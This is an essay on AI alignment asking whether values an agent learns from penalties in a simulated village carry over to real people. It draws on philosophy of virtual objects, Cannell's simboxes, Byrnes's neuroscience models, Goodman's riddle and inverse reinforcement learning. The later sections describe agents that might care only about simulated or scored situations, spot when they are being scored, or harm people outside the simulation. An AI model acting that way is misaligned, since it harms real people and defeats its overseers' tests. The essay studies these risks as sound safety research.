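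The simulated baker differs from the simulated car because a sufficiently improved baker might become a person. The designers could replace the scripts with AI agents as sophisticated as the one in training, which is close to what Cannell has in mind for his simboxes. If those agents are conscious, on Chalmers's view the trainee is living among real minds.

Even if the villagers have minds, their behavior might not show the trainee when they are in pain. If a villager's cry is an animation that plays after every collision, its mind may receive no signal from the collision. The mind may also be suffering while the figure smiles. The trainee would then learn about injury from false examples, even though the villagers were true examples of minds. To prevent this, the designers would have to make damage to the figure register in the villager's mind and have the mind produce the cry.

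Harm is a more mixed case than pain, because only some harms depend on having a particular kind of body. Losing one's memories could harm a mind on any hardware, but a broken wrist requires a bone. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, points out that a digital glass of wine feeds nobody. An agent from a simulated village without hunger might understand that people have minds but not that locking away their food harms them. Permanence also matters. Grabarczyk (2024), in *What Is Real in Virtual Reality?*, notes that a target shot in virtual reality comes back when the user restarts the program. He suggests that people would regard a virtual gun as a specialised gun, not a toy, if it could permanently remove someone's avatar from a world where everybody spent a lot of time. By the same reasoning, permanently deleting a villager with a mind could be a serious harm, while knocking over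 a scripted villager that reappears each morning is no harm.

Using simulated villagers with minds raises a moral problem, because if they provide true examples of harm, somebody is harmed. The designers would be running carts over the feet of beings that, on Chalmers's view, may matter as much as the designers themselves.

### Villagers as fictions

*Virtual fictionalists* think that virtual objects are parts of a fiction. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, imagines a ten-year-old, Tina, who asks for a cat at Christmas and gets a headset with a virtual cat that purrs when she presses a switch. Most people would say she was cheated, but a virtual realist has to say she received a real digital object. Beisbart adds that, on this view, Tina's father, who helps scientists run simulations, must work with real digital galaxies every day. He thinks this adds an unreasonable number of objects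 to the world. He proposes instead that the computer describes a fictional model, and that the cat and the galaxies belong to the model.

Juul objects that virtual things always leave something out. A desk calculator can hold down papers, open a bottle or spread marmalade on toast, and no virtual calculator does all of that. He concludes that virtual objects are partly fictional, however detailed they are. The objection seems weak for calculators, since one that can't open bottles is still a calculator. It is stronger for people, because nobody knows which details a simulated person could lack and still be a person. Pores are presumably unnecessary, but a simulation that omitted too much of the brain would have no mind.

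Fraser describes Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman's view that users of virtual reality imagine a world, with the technology as a prop. Koch reports Chalmers's answer to fictionalists, which is that video games involve fictions because people play roles in them, not because the games are virtual. Chalmers asks where the fiction is when two people meet in the online world Second Life and chat about the weather. Koch replies that the conversation is real but the cosy café and the coffee are fictional. He also objects to the causal argument with an example. If a man dresses up as Gandalf and acts out a rescue, "Gandalf" seems to have certain powers that only the man really has, but it doesn't follow that the man is Gandalf.

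In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2019) answered Beisbart, Juul, and McDonnell and Wildman by giving a fuller account of what digital objects are. According to Fraser, one refinement is that duplicate data structures on several computers can realise a single digital object. Fraser still thinks that virtual objects depend on us more than this account allows. Suppose a video game stores the small Mario and the tall Mario as separate data structures and swaps them when he collects a mushroom. Players count one Mario because in the story he grew. If a taller twin had replaced him in the story, they would count two. The same could be true of a scripted baker whose program swaps in a different figure when she limps, whereas a real baker's identity from one day to the next doesn't depend on a story onlookers tell.

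This dispute matters less than it seems for the scripted villagers. Realists say that the baker is a real data structure and fictionalists say that she is a fictional woman, but neither side thinks that she is a genuine person in our sense. Fictionalism also allows for real minds behind the figures. Koch's Gandalf is a fictional character played by a real man in a robe, and an AI agent that controls the baker might be in that man's position.

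### Villagers as artefacts

Champagne's objection would exclude villagers with minds from the same kind as real people too. He argues that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. Bengal and Siberian tigers are both tigers, but no kind of animal includes both a Siberian tiger and a hologram. This is true even if no zoologist can tell the hologram from a real tiger, because being unable to tell two things apart doesn't put them in the same category. If the comparison holds for people, a simulated person is a kind of simulation, however well it talks.

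The comparison works for tigers, but some artefacts belong to the kind they imitate. Grabarczyk's example is the clock in the corner of a computer screen, which is a real clock. He explains that artefacts are easier to virtualise than natural kinds such as trees because we begin with a function and look for material that can perform it. A tree is there before we describe it, and we keep discovering more about it, so any description of how it works may omit something important. For philosophers such as Dretske, even a perfect virtual tree would lack the evolutionary history of a real one.

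The argument depends on whether a person is more like a clock, which is a designed kind of thing, or a tiger, which is a biological kind. *Human being* looks like a biological kind, and a simulated villager probably isn't one. *Being that can be hurt* is less obviously biological, but nobody designed that kind either. *Against virtual inflationism* proposes a different distinction, on which only social or rule-based things can be virtualised. A simulated village could then contain real games of chess but no real pain, since pain doesn't consist in following rules.

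Champagne also argues that minds need bodies that eat, since even a brain in a vat would need sugar. This shows that a mind needs physical support, but a simulated villager has that too, from a computer and its electricity supply. Whether the support has to be alive is the old question of whether a machine could be conscious, and the hologram example doesn't settle it.

### Care that stays inside a game

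It matters how the agent regards the villagers, as well as what they are. The philosopher Kendall Walton analyses fictions as props in games of make-believe, which have rules about what to imagine. In Fraser's example, a reader of *Dracula* who reads the words "Mina Harker's Journal" imagines that what follows is a page from her diary.

Walton applied this idea to the *paradox of fiction*, which consists of three claims that cannot all be true: readers pity Anna Karenina, nobody can pity someone without believing that she exists, and readers know that Anna does not exist. Walton rejects the first claim as stated. He holds that the reader's tears are real, but that she pities Anna only within the game. His example is a man who grips his seat during a film about a deadly green slime but never thinks of leaving the cinema. Other philosophers reject the second claim and hold that a person can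 really pity someone she knows to be imaginary. On either account, the reader does nothing to help, and adults can be upset by a virtual person's pain while knowing that nobody is there.

The village agent helps people, so it is more like a game player than a novel reader. A player may steer into a virtual ditch to spare a virtual child. If the agent's care is like this, it could arrive in the town, recognise the injured man, believe that he is real and still step over him, because it looked after people only as part of the game. This differs from the earlier case of mistaken context because the agent is right about where it is.

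This explanation seems unlikely for an agent that has known only the village. A child who talks into a banana knows that it isn't a phone, but the agent has nothing to compare the villagers with. Grabarczyk also distinguishes make-believe from playing with toys. Two children who talk through toy walkie-talkies don't need to pretend that they can hear each other. Likewise, the agent doesn't need to imagine that the baker walks and winces, because the baker already does. Fraser makes a similar point about *Tetris*, where most players just see the falling blocks and move them.

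The possibility is more serious for an agent that learned from human writing first, because it would know about games and characters before it met the baker. It might have the right concept of a person and still treat the villagers as characters. That need not be bad for the town. Human readers who pity Anna mostly cared about real people first, and their response to the novel draws on that care. But an agent that had only practised caring inside a game might have no such care to draw on.

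Grabarczyk borrows the historian Johan Huizinga's term *magic circle* for the boundary that keeps what happens in a game from counting outside it. Players often mark this boundary by announcing when the game starts and ends. Training that runs in short episodes, with a reset after each, could teach an agent the same boundary. The designers could test for this by announcing that the session is over while a villager is still under a cart that the agent can still move. If the agent walks away, it has probably been treating the session as a game. Grabarczyk observes that professional sport escaped its magic circle because results accumulate over the years and affect people's lives outside the stadium. The designers could similarly make the boundary harder to learn by never resetting the village and by giving its events consequences elsewhere.

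### Who should live in the village

There is one more kind of villager the designers could use, a figure controlled by a human player. The views then compare as follows:

| Behind the figure | Chalmers | Fictionalists | Champagne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script | A real digital object, but not a person | A fictional person | An artefact |
| An AI agent | A person, if it is conscious | Possibly a real mind with a fictional body | An artefact |
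| A human player | A person with a virtual body | A person in a fictional setting | A person, seen through an artefact |

Even if the simulated villagers had minds, the agent would not be guaranteed to learn the right value, since it could still come to care only about minds in that village. Their having minds would help mainly if the agent cares about whatever the villagers really were and looks into its past. It would then find that they had minds, which would give it a reason to count the man on the pavement as another mind.

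Human players are the only villagers that all three views accept as people. But a cart that runs over a player's virtual foot doesn't injure her, so the original penalty would teach the agent to protect a virtual body that can't be hurt. The designers would have to penalise things that do harm a player, such as deceiving her or destroying a house she has spent a month building. An agent trained this way would have experience of harming real people and of avoiding such harm, but no experience of physical injury.

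## How built-in reward could attach to a learned concept of people

Suitable villagers would give the agent good examples of people, but examples alone would not make it care about them. Something has to connect the reward, which the designers fix before the agent has learned anything, to the concept of a person that the agent forms later. Cannell and Byrnes have each proposed a mechanism, based on what they think happens in the human brain. The details of the mechanism affect what the agent's value ends up being about.

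### The wiring problem

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell argues that learning what other people want is the easy part. An agent that lives among others has to predict what they will do, and modelling their goals is an efficient way to do that, so a capable agent will develop such models even if no one planned it. In what Cannell calls a "gross simplification", the designers would then make the agent altruistic by replacing its own goals with a weighted average of the goals it attributes to others.

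Finding those models inside the agent is hard because a programmer who writes the reward function in advance doesn't know where or when they will form, just as the mouse's genome could not refer to its learned concept of a bird. Byrnes addresses the same problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). When someone insults you, the pattern of activity in your cortex that represents the insult somehow has to set off an inborn reaction.

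The village penalty has the same problem, even though its code can read every health number directly. The code reads those numbers from the simulator's memory, but the penalty has to attach to a concept inside the agent. The penalty only signals that something bad has happened, so a mechanism in the agent still has to determine which of the many concepts active at that moment becomes something to avoid.

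### Matching a crude detector to a learned concept

Cannell thinks evolution probably solved the problem by *correlation-guided proxy matching*, where the proxy is a crude inborn stand-in for a concept that the brain will learn later. For faces, it would work like this:

1. The genome builds a simple detector into an old part of the brain. A newborn's face detector, Cannell says, is not much more than a detector of smiley faces.
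2. The cortex starts with random settings and learns to predict what the senses will deliver next. As it learns, some of its circuits come to respond to faces.
3. When a face appears, the detector and the face circuit fire together. Other learned circuits coincide with the detector less often, so the correlation singles out the face circuit and a connection forms.
4. The face circuit keeps improving with experience, and the old reward machinery benefits from the improvement.

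The detector can be quite inaccurate. Suppose it fires 100 times in a week, 80 times at faces and 20 times at knots in a plank. A learned face circuit fires at the same 80 faces and at 40 more in profile, which the detector misses. A learned knot circuit fires 200 times, including those 20. The detector and the face circuit fire together 80 of the 140 times either fires, or 57%. For the knot circuit, the figure is 20 of 280, or 7%. The face circuit matches the detector much better, even though the detector is wrong a fifth of the time and misses a third of the faces.

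Cannell extends this to empathy. People show their emotions in their facial expressions, pupils, blinking and tone of voice. Inborn circuits that detect these signs could help locate the learned representation of what another person feels. The brain uses the same representation when it imagines the future, so imagining how a friend would feel can discourage someone from a plan.

Cannell's evidence is mostly that the mechanism would explain certain mistakes. People feel sexual attraction to pictures, even to abstract humanoid shapes, and they get angry at inanimate objects. Jealousy is less prone to such mistakes, perhaps because it needs two matches, one to a desired person and one to signs that this person wants somebody else. The match has to happen in a limited period of early life, which could explain why imprinting goes wrong in young animals raised in unusual surroundings. But these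 cases would fit almost any theory in which a crude trigger trains a learned response. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls the idea "very much on the right track" but expects human social instincts to be more complicated than Cannell does, with perhaps thirty inborn reactions rather than five.

In the village, the penalty takes the place of the crude detector. A circuit for cries and a circuit for a being getting hurt both fire whenever the penalty does, so correlation can't determine which one the value attaches to. Timing might determine it, since Cannell expects an inborn detector to match up with a learned circuit early, while the learned circuits are still simple. The circuit for cries would probably develop first, so the value would start out attached to rendered entities.

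The agent's value might not stay attached to cries. In Cannell's account, learned circuits improve by getting better at prediction, so the circuit for cries would come to reflect whatever helps to predict them. If the villagers are scripts, the collision routine is what predicts their cries, and the value would drift towards that feature of the simulator. If the villagers have minds that produce their cries, the predictor is their pain, and the value would drift towards the abstract kind.

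Delaying the match might let the agent form a better concept first, but the agent needs some other motivation in the meantime. Cannell proposes *empowerment*, roughly the pursuit of control over one's own future, to motivate the young agent until concern for others takes over. He warns that switching too early could leave the agent with poor models of other people, while switching too late could produce a powerful selfish agent.

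The designers could also replace the penalty with crude detectors that respond to face-like patterns and cries in the input from the agent's camera and microphone. These detectors would make mistakes that the health number never makes, but they would still work in the town, where people also have faces and cry out when hurt.

### Predictors trained by inborn reactions

Byrnes's mechanism also begins with crude inborn rules, such as the detector for three dark blobs. When one of these rules fires, it triggers what Byrnes now calls the *social attention reflex*, which he compares to the startle reflex and to the way people turn towards a sudden noise. The reflex is fast and involuntary, and it affects both attention and internal signals such as pleasure and arousal.

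The reflex provides training examples for learned predictors, which Byrnes calls *thought assessors*. They take the current activity of the world model as input and learn to predict inborn signals. Byrnes thinks there are dozens to hundreds of them, including ones for disgust and arousal. After enough encounters, a predictor responds to the thought of a person even when no face is in view, for example when a woman thinks of a friend abroad.

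Every time the woman thinks of her friend and no face appears, the predictor gets an example that should teach it to stop responding. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem also adjusts how fast the predictors learn, so it could preserve what they have learned by slowing learning when no trigger is present. The steering part of the brain can also *defer* to a predictor, treating its prediction as if it were the inborn signal. The thought of the friend can then be pleasant or painful in its own right. Byrnes presents all this as a sketch. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says his examples only indicate what kinds of algorithm to look for.

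If Byrnes is right, a doll can affect someone in two ways. It may trigger the inborn rule directly, because its eyes and mouth are in the right places. It may also activate parts of the world model that real people activate, such as the idea of somebody small who is upset, and the trained predictors then respond to that. Byrnes makes the same distinction for landscapes, which people might like because of an inborn visual rule or because they resemble something that triggered the rule in childhood. A cartoon desk lamp with no face can be touching in the second way alone if the animator makes it hesitate and droop. The viewer knows that nobody is there, but this knowledge is only one pattern in the world model, and the predictors may give it little weight.

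A predictor can draw on many features at once, so its training may produce a blend. Suppose the village agent has one, with the penalty as its inborn signal, and that its estimate of how bad an event is depends on three features:

badness = *a* × L + *b* × K + *c* × V

Here L is 1 if someone looks and sounds injured, K is 1 if a being that can be hurt gets hurt, and V is 1 if the victim is a villager; otherwise each is 0. Every injury in the village has all three features and lowers the reward by one point. Training therefore requires the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to add up to 1 but doesn't determine them individually.

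If each weight is a third, a cyclist in the town who breaks his wrist and cries out scores two thirds. A man who collapses silently and an actor pretending to be hurt each score one third. The agent would care about real strangers, but less than about villagers, and it would treat the silent man as no more urgent than the actor. Another agent with an identical record in the village might have *b* = 0 and would ignore the silent man. The health number isn't in the formula because the agent has never seen it, and the predictor can use only what the world model represents. If the agent worked out that villagers have a hidden store of health, that could become a fourth feature.

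An agent that keeps learning after the move may not keep these weights. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that for a brain-like AI that spends a long time in the real world, designers "should mostly forget about the childhood environment". Grown children who move to a distant city often adopt whatever behaviour suits them there, whether or not their parents approve. By the same reasoning, the AI's eventual behaviour will depend on its reward function and the real world.

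This is another reason to prefer crude detectors to the health number. If the detectors respond to real faces and cries, the predictors start learning about the townspeople on the first morning, and experience could correct a poor value from the village. The penalty based on the health number never fires again, and the result depends on how the designers' code treats a missing penalty. If it counts as a score of zero, the agent learns from every injured townsperson that injuries aren't bad, and its aversion fades. If it counts as no information, the steering part defers to the predictor, and the agent keeps whatever value it brought from the village.

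### Whether concern for others transfers between worlds

Cannell would test designs of this kind in simboxes. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might resemble the game *Minecraft*, and the most elaborate would be whole fantasy worlds, with magic in place of technology. Agents would grow up there, cooperating and competing until one gained overwhelming power. That agent would then have to either give up its life to resurrect and empower all the others or rule the world at their expense.

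Human judges would score the agents without the agents knowing. Cannell also wants to keep out religions that promise rewards for kindness in an afterlife, because a selfish agent that believed in one would have a reason to behave well.

He expects good results to carry over mainly because he thinks intelligence and alignment don't depend on physical details. In an online discussion, he contrasted them with nuclear weapons, where a simulation may have to get the physics exactly right. This seems to conflict with his remark that an agent from a cartoon world could see only cartoons, because "the mind absorbs only the patterns of the world it observes." If so, it's not obvious how such an agent's concept of other agents could apply to us.

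The two claims are compatible if the first is about what the agent's concept covers and the second is about recognising those things. For example, someone who has played chess only by writing down moves understands checkmate, but may not recognise one on a carved ivory set.

But a mind that learns from the patterns around it could also form a narrower concept of an agent than ours. Cannell, for example, said in reply to a review that he would make minds in his simboxes entirely separate from matter, so that nobody inside could build a computer. An agent from such a world might recognise the townspeople as agents and want them to do well, but not realise that a blow to the head can destroy a mind.

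A participant in the earlier discussion asked whether Cannell would put real humans in the simbox. If the simbox had no humans, they would be outside what the agents had trained on, but it was unclear how to include them safely. Cannell replied that humans might take part early on but weren't essential. Cannell said the agents should learn to serve the values of many different agents in many situations, so that their concern would generalise beyond any one set of values. Designs that passed the tests could then be used in the real world, where the agents would learn human values.

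Varying the villagers should help. If some are silent giants and others are talking foxes, injuries no longer share a characteristic look or sound, so the weight *a* in the formula has to shrink. The weight *c* is harder to reduce, because every giant and fox still lives in the village. Adding more worlds would help reduce *c* only if the same agent lived in several of them, and Cannell says that agents will generally be born and die in one.

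His proposal tests the design, rather than a single agent, in many worlds. A design that succeeds in fifty simboxes has produced agents that care about others in whichever world they grow up in. That is relevant evidence about a final agent that grows up among real people, but much weaker evidence about an agent raised in the village, which has to care about people in a world where it did not grow up.

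Even the final agent might depend on the simulation. To avoid copying all the inborn human detectors of emotion, Cannell suggests raising some early agents in a simulated world, finding the circuits that represent other agents' goals, trimming them and building them into later agents as the inborn proxy. If a later agent grew up in the real world, its proxy would have to respond to real people despite having developed on simulated ones. Like the newborn's face detector, it would only need to respond to them more reliably than to other things, but a proxy tuned to cartoon figures might fail even at that.

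The participant also doubted that recognising agency is a simple universal principle. A basic animatronic robot can give a strong impression of agency, and an AI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing. Cannell agreed that the human mechanism is arguably too general, and used this to explain why people act altruistically towards animals and even hypothetical beings. Some of this overgenerality is unavoidable with a village of scripted characters, because any concept that correctly applies to both the scripted baker and the man on the pavement will probably apply to the robot too.

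### Assigning value to a chosen concept

Byrnes has also considered a more direct approach, in which the designers wait for the AI to learn a suitable concept, then find it and assign it a high value. He compares this to someone hearing their idol declare that the moon is wonderful. Any thought involving the moon may then have positive *valence* (be attractive) for the admirer. Moon posters become appealing, and a villain's plot to blow up the moon becomes upsetting.

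Byrnes's example of a concept to choose for an AI is "human flourishing". The designers could let the AI watch videos, note which of its internal units are active when someone says those words, and set the value of those units very high, and perhaps the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to deceive itself into believing that humans are flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, just as a moon enthusiast wouldn't be satisfied with a paper moon taped to the ceiling.

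This would help the village's designers. If the agent has learned English, they can choose the concept behind the word "person" as the target of the penalty, instead of hoping that the penalty attaches to that concept rather than to a visual category. But they still have to identify the concept inside the agent, and the obvious way is again by correlation. Byrnes points out that the units active during a video might represent flourishing, a person *saying* "human flourishing", or a person saying it *in a video*. He would check by studying when else the units activate and what they connect to. He also thinks it is particularly important for the AI to understand that the real world is real and videos are not, which might require some training with a robot body.

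Researchers at Anthropic set a rough precedent when they found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their language model Claude and amplified it. The model then brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question and described the bridge as its own physical form. So engineers can find a learned concept and increase its influence, at least for a famous landmark. But a model can be preoccupied with the bridge without having the goal of keeping it standing.

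Byrnes also worries that the AI might later come to pursue useful habits, such as recharging a battery, at the expense of people, because those habits would need some value of their own. The concept could also break up as the AI learned more, because the things that usually go together in human flourishing might not do so in unfamiliar situations. He says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but calls it the least bad plan he knows.

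### Whether training can aim values at the world

Cannell and Byrnes both assume that an AI can come to value things in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues that nobody knows how to bring this about on purpose. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he asks for very little: he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. One of his reasons for thinking that current methods fall short even of this is that they train an AI on its sense data and its reward, and no known method makes it care about the objects behind them. A camera might show a square full of contented people because they are contented, or because somebody has hung a picture in front of the lens. A score calculated from the camera's output is the same either way. (The *pointers problem*, the difficulty of specifying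 a goal in terms of an AI's learned concepts, is closely related.)

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has replied that people come to care about real things, even though a brain also learns from sense data and inborn reward, and the genome cannot refer to learned concepts. For example, a father who wants his daughter to be safe would refuse a pill that only made him believe she was. So at least one learning process driven by reward produces values about the world, and researchers can study how it does so. Turner has also sketched a way to make an AI value diamonds. As Byrnes describes it in his response to Cannell, designers would guess what a young AI is thinking in different situations and time the rewards to strengthen the thoughts they want. Byrnes says this could well fail, but that it gives at least some idea of where to look for failures.

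Yudkowsky accepts that human motives are partly about things in the world. But he objects that nobody chose what those things would be, and that nobody can produce motives about a target of their choice. The human case shows that such values are possible, but not how a designer could produce a particular one. Byrnes likewise expects any training procedure to produce an AI whose goals differ somewhat from the intended ones. He would therefore ask whether we would want the goals that each procedure actually produces.

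The human case is also less encouraging for an agent trained in the village than for an AI that grows up among people. A child loves the person behind her father's appearance, and that person is real. If the village agent likewise comes to value whatever is behind a scripted villager's appearance, it will value a collision routine. The man on the pavement might then be better off with an agent whose value had stayed attached to faces and cries.

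## Mathematical results on what training can and cannot settle

A penalty for falling health numbers fits several values equally well, because faces, cries, collision routines and injuries all occur together in the village. Designers can separate some of these by adding scenes where one occurs without the others. But a two-line proof shows that one ambiguity would remain whatever scenes they added.

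### Scenes that separate three rules

Suppose the agent might learn any of three rules from its penalties. The first is that it loses a point when a cart damages a round-headed figure, since every villager has a round head. The second is that it loses a point when a cart damages something with a health number. The third is that it loses a point when a cart hurts a being that can be hurt. The rules make these predictions for five scenes, assuming that the agent's world model counts villagers as beings that can be hurt:

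| A cart hits | Round-headed figures | Things with a health number | Beings that can be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A haystack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A breakable crate that has a health number | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A scarecrow with a pumpkin for a head and no health number | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A villager redrawn as a triangle | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Bakers and haystacks can't separate the rules, however many of them the carts hit. Many video games give breakable objects a health number, so if the agent smashes a crate and loses nothing, the second rule is wrong, though the first could still be right. Flattening the scarecrow without losing anything would rule out only the first rule. Both results together would leave only the third. A pumpkin-headed scarecrow with a health number would rule out the first two rules at once. The triangular villager would rule out the first rule but not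 the second.

Compound rules are harder to eliminate. "Round-headed figures with a health number" gives the right answer for the first four scenes, so the designers also need the scene with the triangle. "Things with a health number, except crates" gives the right answer for all five, so they need another scene with a breakable vase. However many scenes they add, some wrong rule will still fit them all, though the rules that remain become more and more contrived.

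Adding objects also can't eliminate a rule that the designers create when they write the penalty. The program has to consult something, such as a stored list of villagers, to decide whose injuries count, so "things on the program's list" predicts every penalty perfectly. If people award the penalties by hand, the matching rule is "whatever makes the judge press the button". An agent that has never come across the list or the judge is unlikely to form either rule, but one that understood how its training worked could.

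### A restriction that no simulated scene can reveal

Now suppose the designers have somehow eliminated all of these, and the agent's rule is definitely about people. It could still be about people in general or only about people in this simulator. The proof that training can't separate the two is as follows:

1. Everything in a simulated scene is in the simulator, so something in the scene is a person if and only if it is a person in this simulator.
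2. The two rules therefore pick out the same things in every simulated scene, and they earn the same reward there.

The proof holds for any number and variety of scenes, so adding giants and foxes would not help. Raising an agent in fifty different simulators would rule out values about people in only one of those simulators, but its values could still be about people in simulations generally.

The same reasoning applies to much more harmful rules. An agent that protected people inside the simulator and rammed them outside it would have a perfect record in the village. For any way of treating the townspeople, some rule prescribes it and fits all of the village penalties.

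Every learner has to go beyond its data somehow, and the proof shows only that the rewards from the village don't by themselves determine how. It doesn't show that an agent is likely to learn the restricted rule or the nasty one.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary evidence in the 1950s and called it the new riddle of induction. Something is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the emeralds that miners first dig up after the date. In the village example, the move to the town corresponds to the date.

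Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Most people find "grue" contrived because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. But suppose another word, *bleen*, is defined like "grue" with green and blue swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

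This is a problem for the hope that the village agent will prefer "people" because it is the more natural category. English speakers start with "person" and add "in this simulator" to get the restricted rule. But an agent that has met only villagers may have started with a single concept that includes everything villagers have in common, such as how they are drawn and where they live. For that agent, the broad category could be the contrived one, because it would have to be defined as "villagers or beings outside the simulator".

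Goodman proposed that we trust words with a good record of past predictions, which he called *entrenchment*. People have made successful predictions with "green" for centuries, but not with "grue". Entrenchment can't help an agent that knows only the village, because every past prediction that succeeded with "people" would have succeeded equally with "people in this simulator". It might help an agent that learned human language first, because the agent would learn the word "person" along with speakers' long habit of applying it to strangers and foreigners.

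### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

A common way to make a preference for natural rules precise is to measure each rule's length in the learner's internal language. Length is counted in *bits*, or yes-or-no choices, and each extra bit halves a rule's starting probability. If restricting a rule to this simulator adds 8 bits, "people" starts out 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as "people in this simulator". If the restriction adds only 2 bits, "people" starts out 4 times as probable. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many bits the restriction adds in a real agent.

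Experience in the village does not change the odds, whether they start at 256 to 1 or 4 to 1. After each observation, a learner that follows Bayes' rule multiplies its odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave that observation. The two rules predict every simulated penalty equally well, so this ratio is 1 for every scene, even over a million scenes.

Adding "in this simulator" to a rule makes the rule longer, and how much longer depends on which ideas the agent already has. The agent has to refer to the idea of this simulator. Picking one idea out of 256 that it uses equally often takes 8 bits, and picking one out of 4 takes 2. An agent without the idea must first build it from others, such as the ideas of a machine and a program, which could take far more than 8 bits. An agent that already represents "this is a simulation", as some language models seem to represent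 being tested, only has to refer to it. If the agent constantly uses the idea to predict what will happen next, the idea will have a short name in an efficient internal language.

This supports Cannell's plan to keep the idea of a simulation out of the simbox, at least while the value is forming. An agent that learns about computers only after its value has settled gets the short name too late for it to affect the original choice of rule. But the plan does not help with an agent whose basic concept was always "villager", because that agent never had to add a restriction.

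Whether odds of 4 to 1 are reassuring depends on how training selects a rule. If it always selects the most probable one, 4 to 1 is as safe as 256 to 1. If it instead selects each rule with a chance equal to that rule's probability, then at 4 to 1 (2 bits) the designers should expect about four restricted agents in a batch of twenty, though all twenty would behave identically in the village. At 256 to 1 (8 bits), they should expect about one restricted agent in every thirteen batches.

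There may also be many restrictions that fit. The agent's rule might cover only people who live within a day's walk of the well, people it met before the move, or people without pores. If fifty such restrictions each add 8 bits to the rule, the restricted rules together are 50/256 as probable as the plain rule, and the odds in favour of "people" fall from 256:1 to about 5:1.

An actual neural network doesn't list rules and count their bits, and the rules it tends to learn depend on its design and training method. It may also learn a blend of several rules. The calculation is best read as an explanation of why the agent's other concepts matter, not as a forecast.

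### One case from the real world

Suppose that in the town the agent lets a trolley bump into a pedestrian, who cries out, and the designers take off a point. The broad rule, "people", predicts this penalty, but the restricted rule, "people in this simulator", doesn't. If neither rule allows exceptions, this one case eliminates the restricted rule. If each rule gives the wrong prediction 1% of the time, the penalty is 99 times as likely under the broad rule. Odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the broad rule become 396 to 1, and odds of 256 to 1 become 25,344 to 1. A million more scenes in the village would not have changed the odds.

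Training on real cases can also settle the weights in a blended value. In the earlier formula for how bad an event is, *a* was the weight on looking and sounding injured, *b* the weight on a being that can be hurt getting hurt, and *c* the weight on the victim being a villager. Village training required only that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. The pedestrian looked and sounded injured and got hurt, but isn't a villager, so a one-point penalty requires *a* + *b* = 1, and *c* must be 0. If the agent also loses a point when someone collapses without a sound, *b* must be 1 and *a* must be 0. Two well-chosen cases therefore settle all three weights, provided that the agent's value is a weighted sum of these three features.

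If a real pedestrian gets hurt and the agent registers a score of zero instead of a penalty, the odds shift from 4 to 1 for the broad rule to about 25 to 1 against it. Designers who left the old health-number code running in the town, and let a missing penalty count as zero, would therefore train the agent to adopt the restriction.

Even when a case is properly penalised, the agent may have learned the rule "people, in situations that somebody is scoring". This rule fits every penalty in the village and the one in the town, and the two-line proof works for it with "scored" in place of "simulated". No reward can eliminate it, because giving a reward is a way of scoring a situation. The designers can only hope that the restriction is hard for the agent to apply, but it will be easy for one that is good at telling when somebody is scoring it.

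### Inferring what an agent values from its behaviour

The designers can see the agent's choices and want to know what it values. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of this problem. Researchers model an agent as moving between *states*, the possible situations in its world, and try to infer from its choices how much it values each state. They call these values the agent's reward function. For the village agent, the function that explains its choices is what it learned to value, which may differ from the line of code that trained it.

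*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes three obstacles to inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten or adding five to each does not change how an agent behaves, so an observer cannot detect such a change and does not need to. An agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so no behaviour can refute indifference. Amin and Singh treat these two obstacles as harmless and concentrate on a more serious one, which is that the agent may never have been in a situation that revealed its preferences. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value *y* a little and pass through it when doing so does not lengthen its path. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the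 agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four steps away.

Amin and Singh prove that a sufficiently powerful experimenter can eliminate this second kind of ambiguity. The experimenter may set any rules for how actions lead from one state to another. The method has two stages:

1. Offer the agent a choice between pairs of states, keep the winners and repeat, as in a knockout tournament. This finds the agent's favourite state, and a similar tournament finds its least favourite.
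2. For each other state, offer a choice between having that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the gamble's probability until the agent is indifferent. That probability gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best.

The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows very slowly with the number of states. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 27 experiments are enough. Amin and Singh also simulated a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid where the best square was worth 10 points. Even the best method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 points when it used a single maze.

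The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally, that the observer sees what the agent would do in every state, and that the set of states is fixed. The designers could use the method to measure exactly how much the agent values the baker's foot, a crate and a scarecrow. But the town's market square isn't a state of the village, and the experimenter can only rearrange existing states.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose with some randomness, so that they take better actions more often but occasionally take every action. This gives an observer more information, because the frequencies show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. It still isn't enough in a single environment. For a fixed pattern of behaviour, and for any assignment *v* of long-run values to states, Cao and colleagues show that exactly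 one reward function fits:

reward(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average *v* of the next state)

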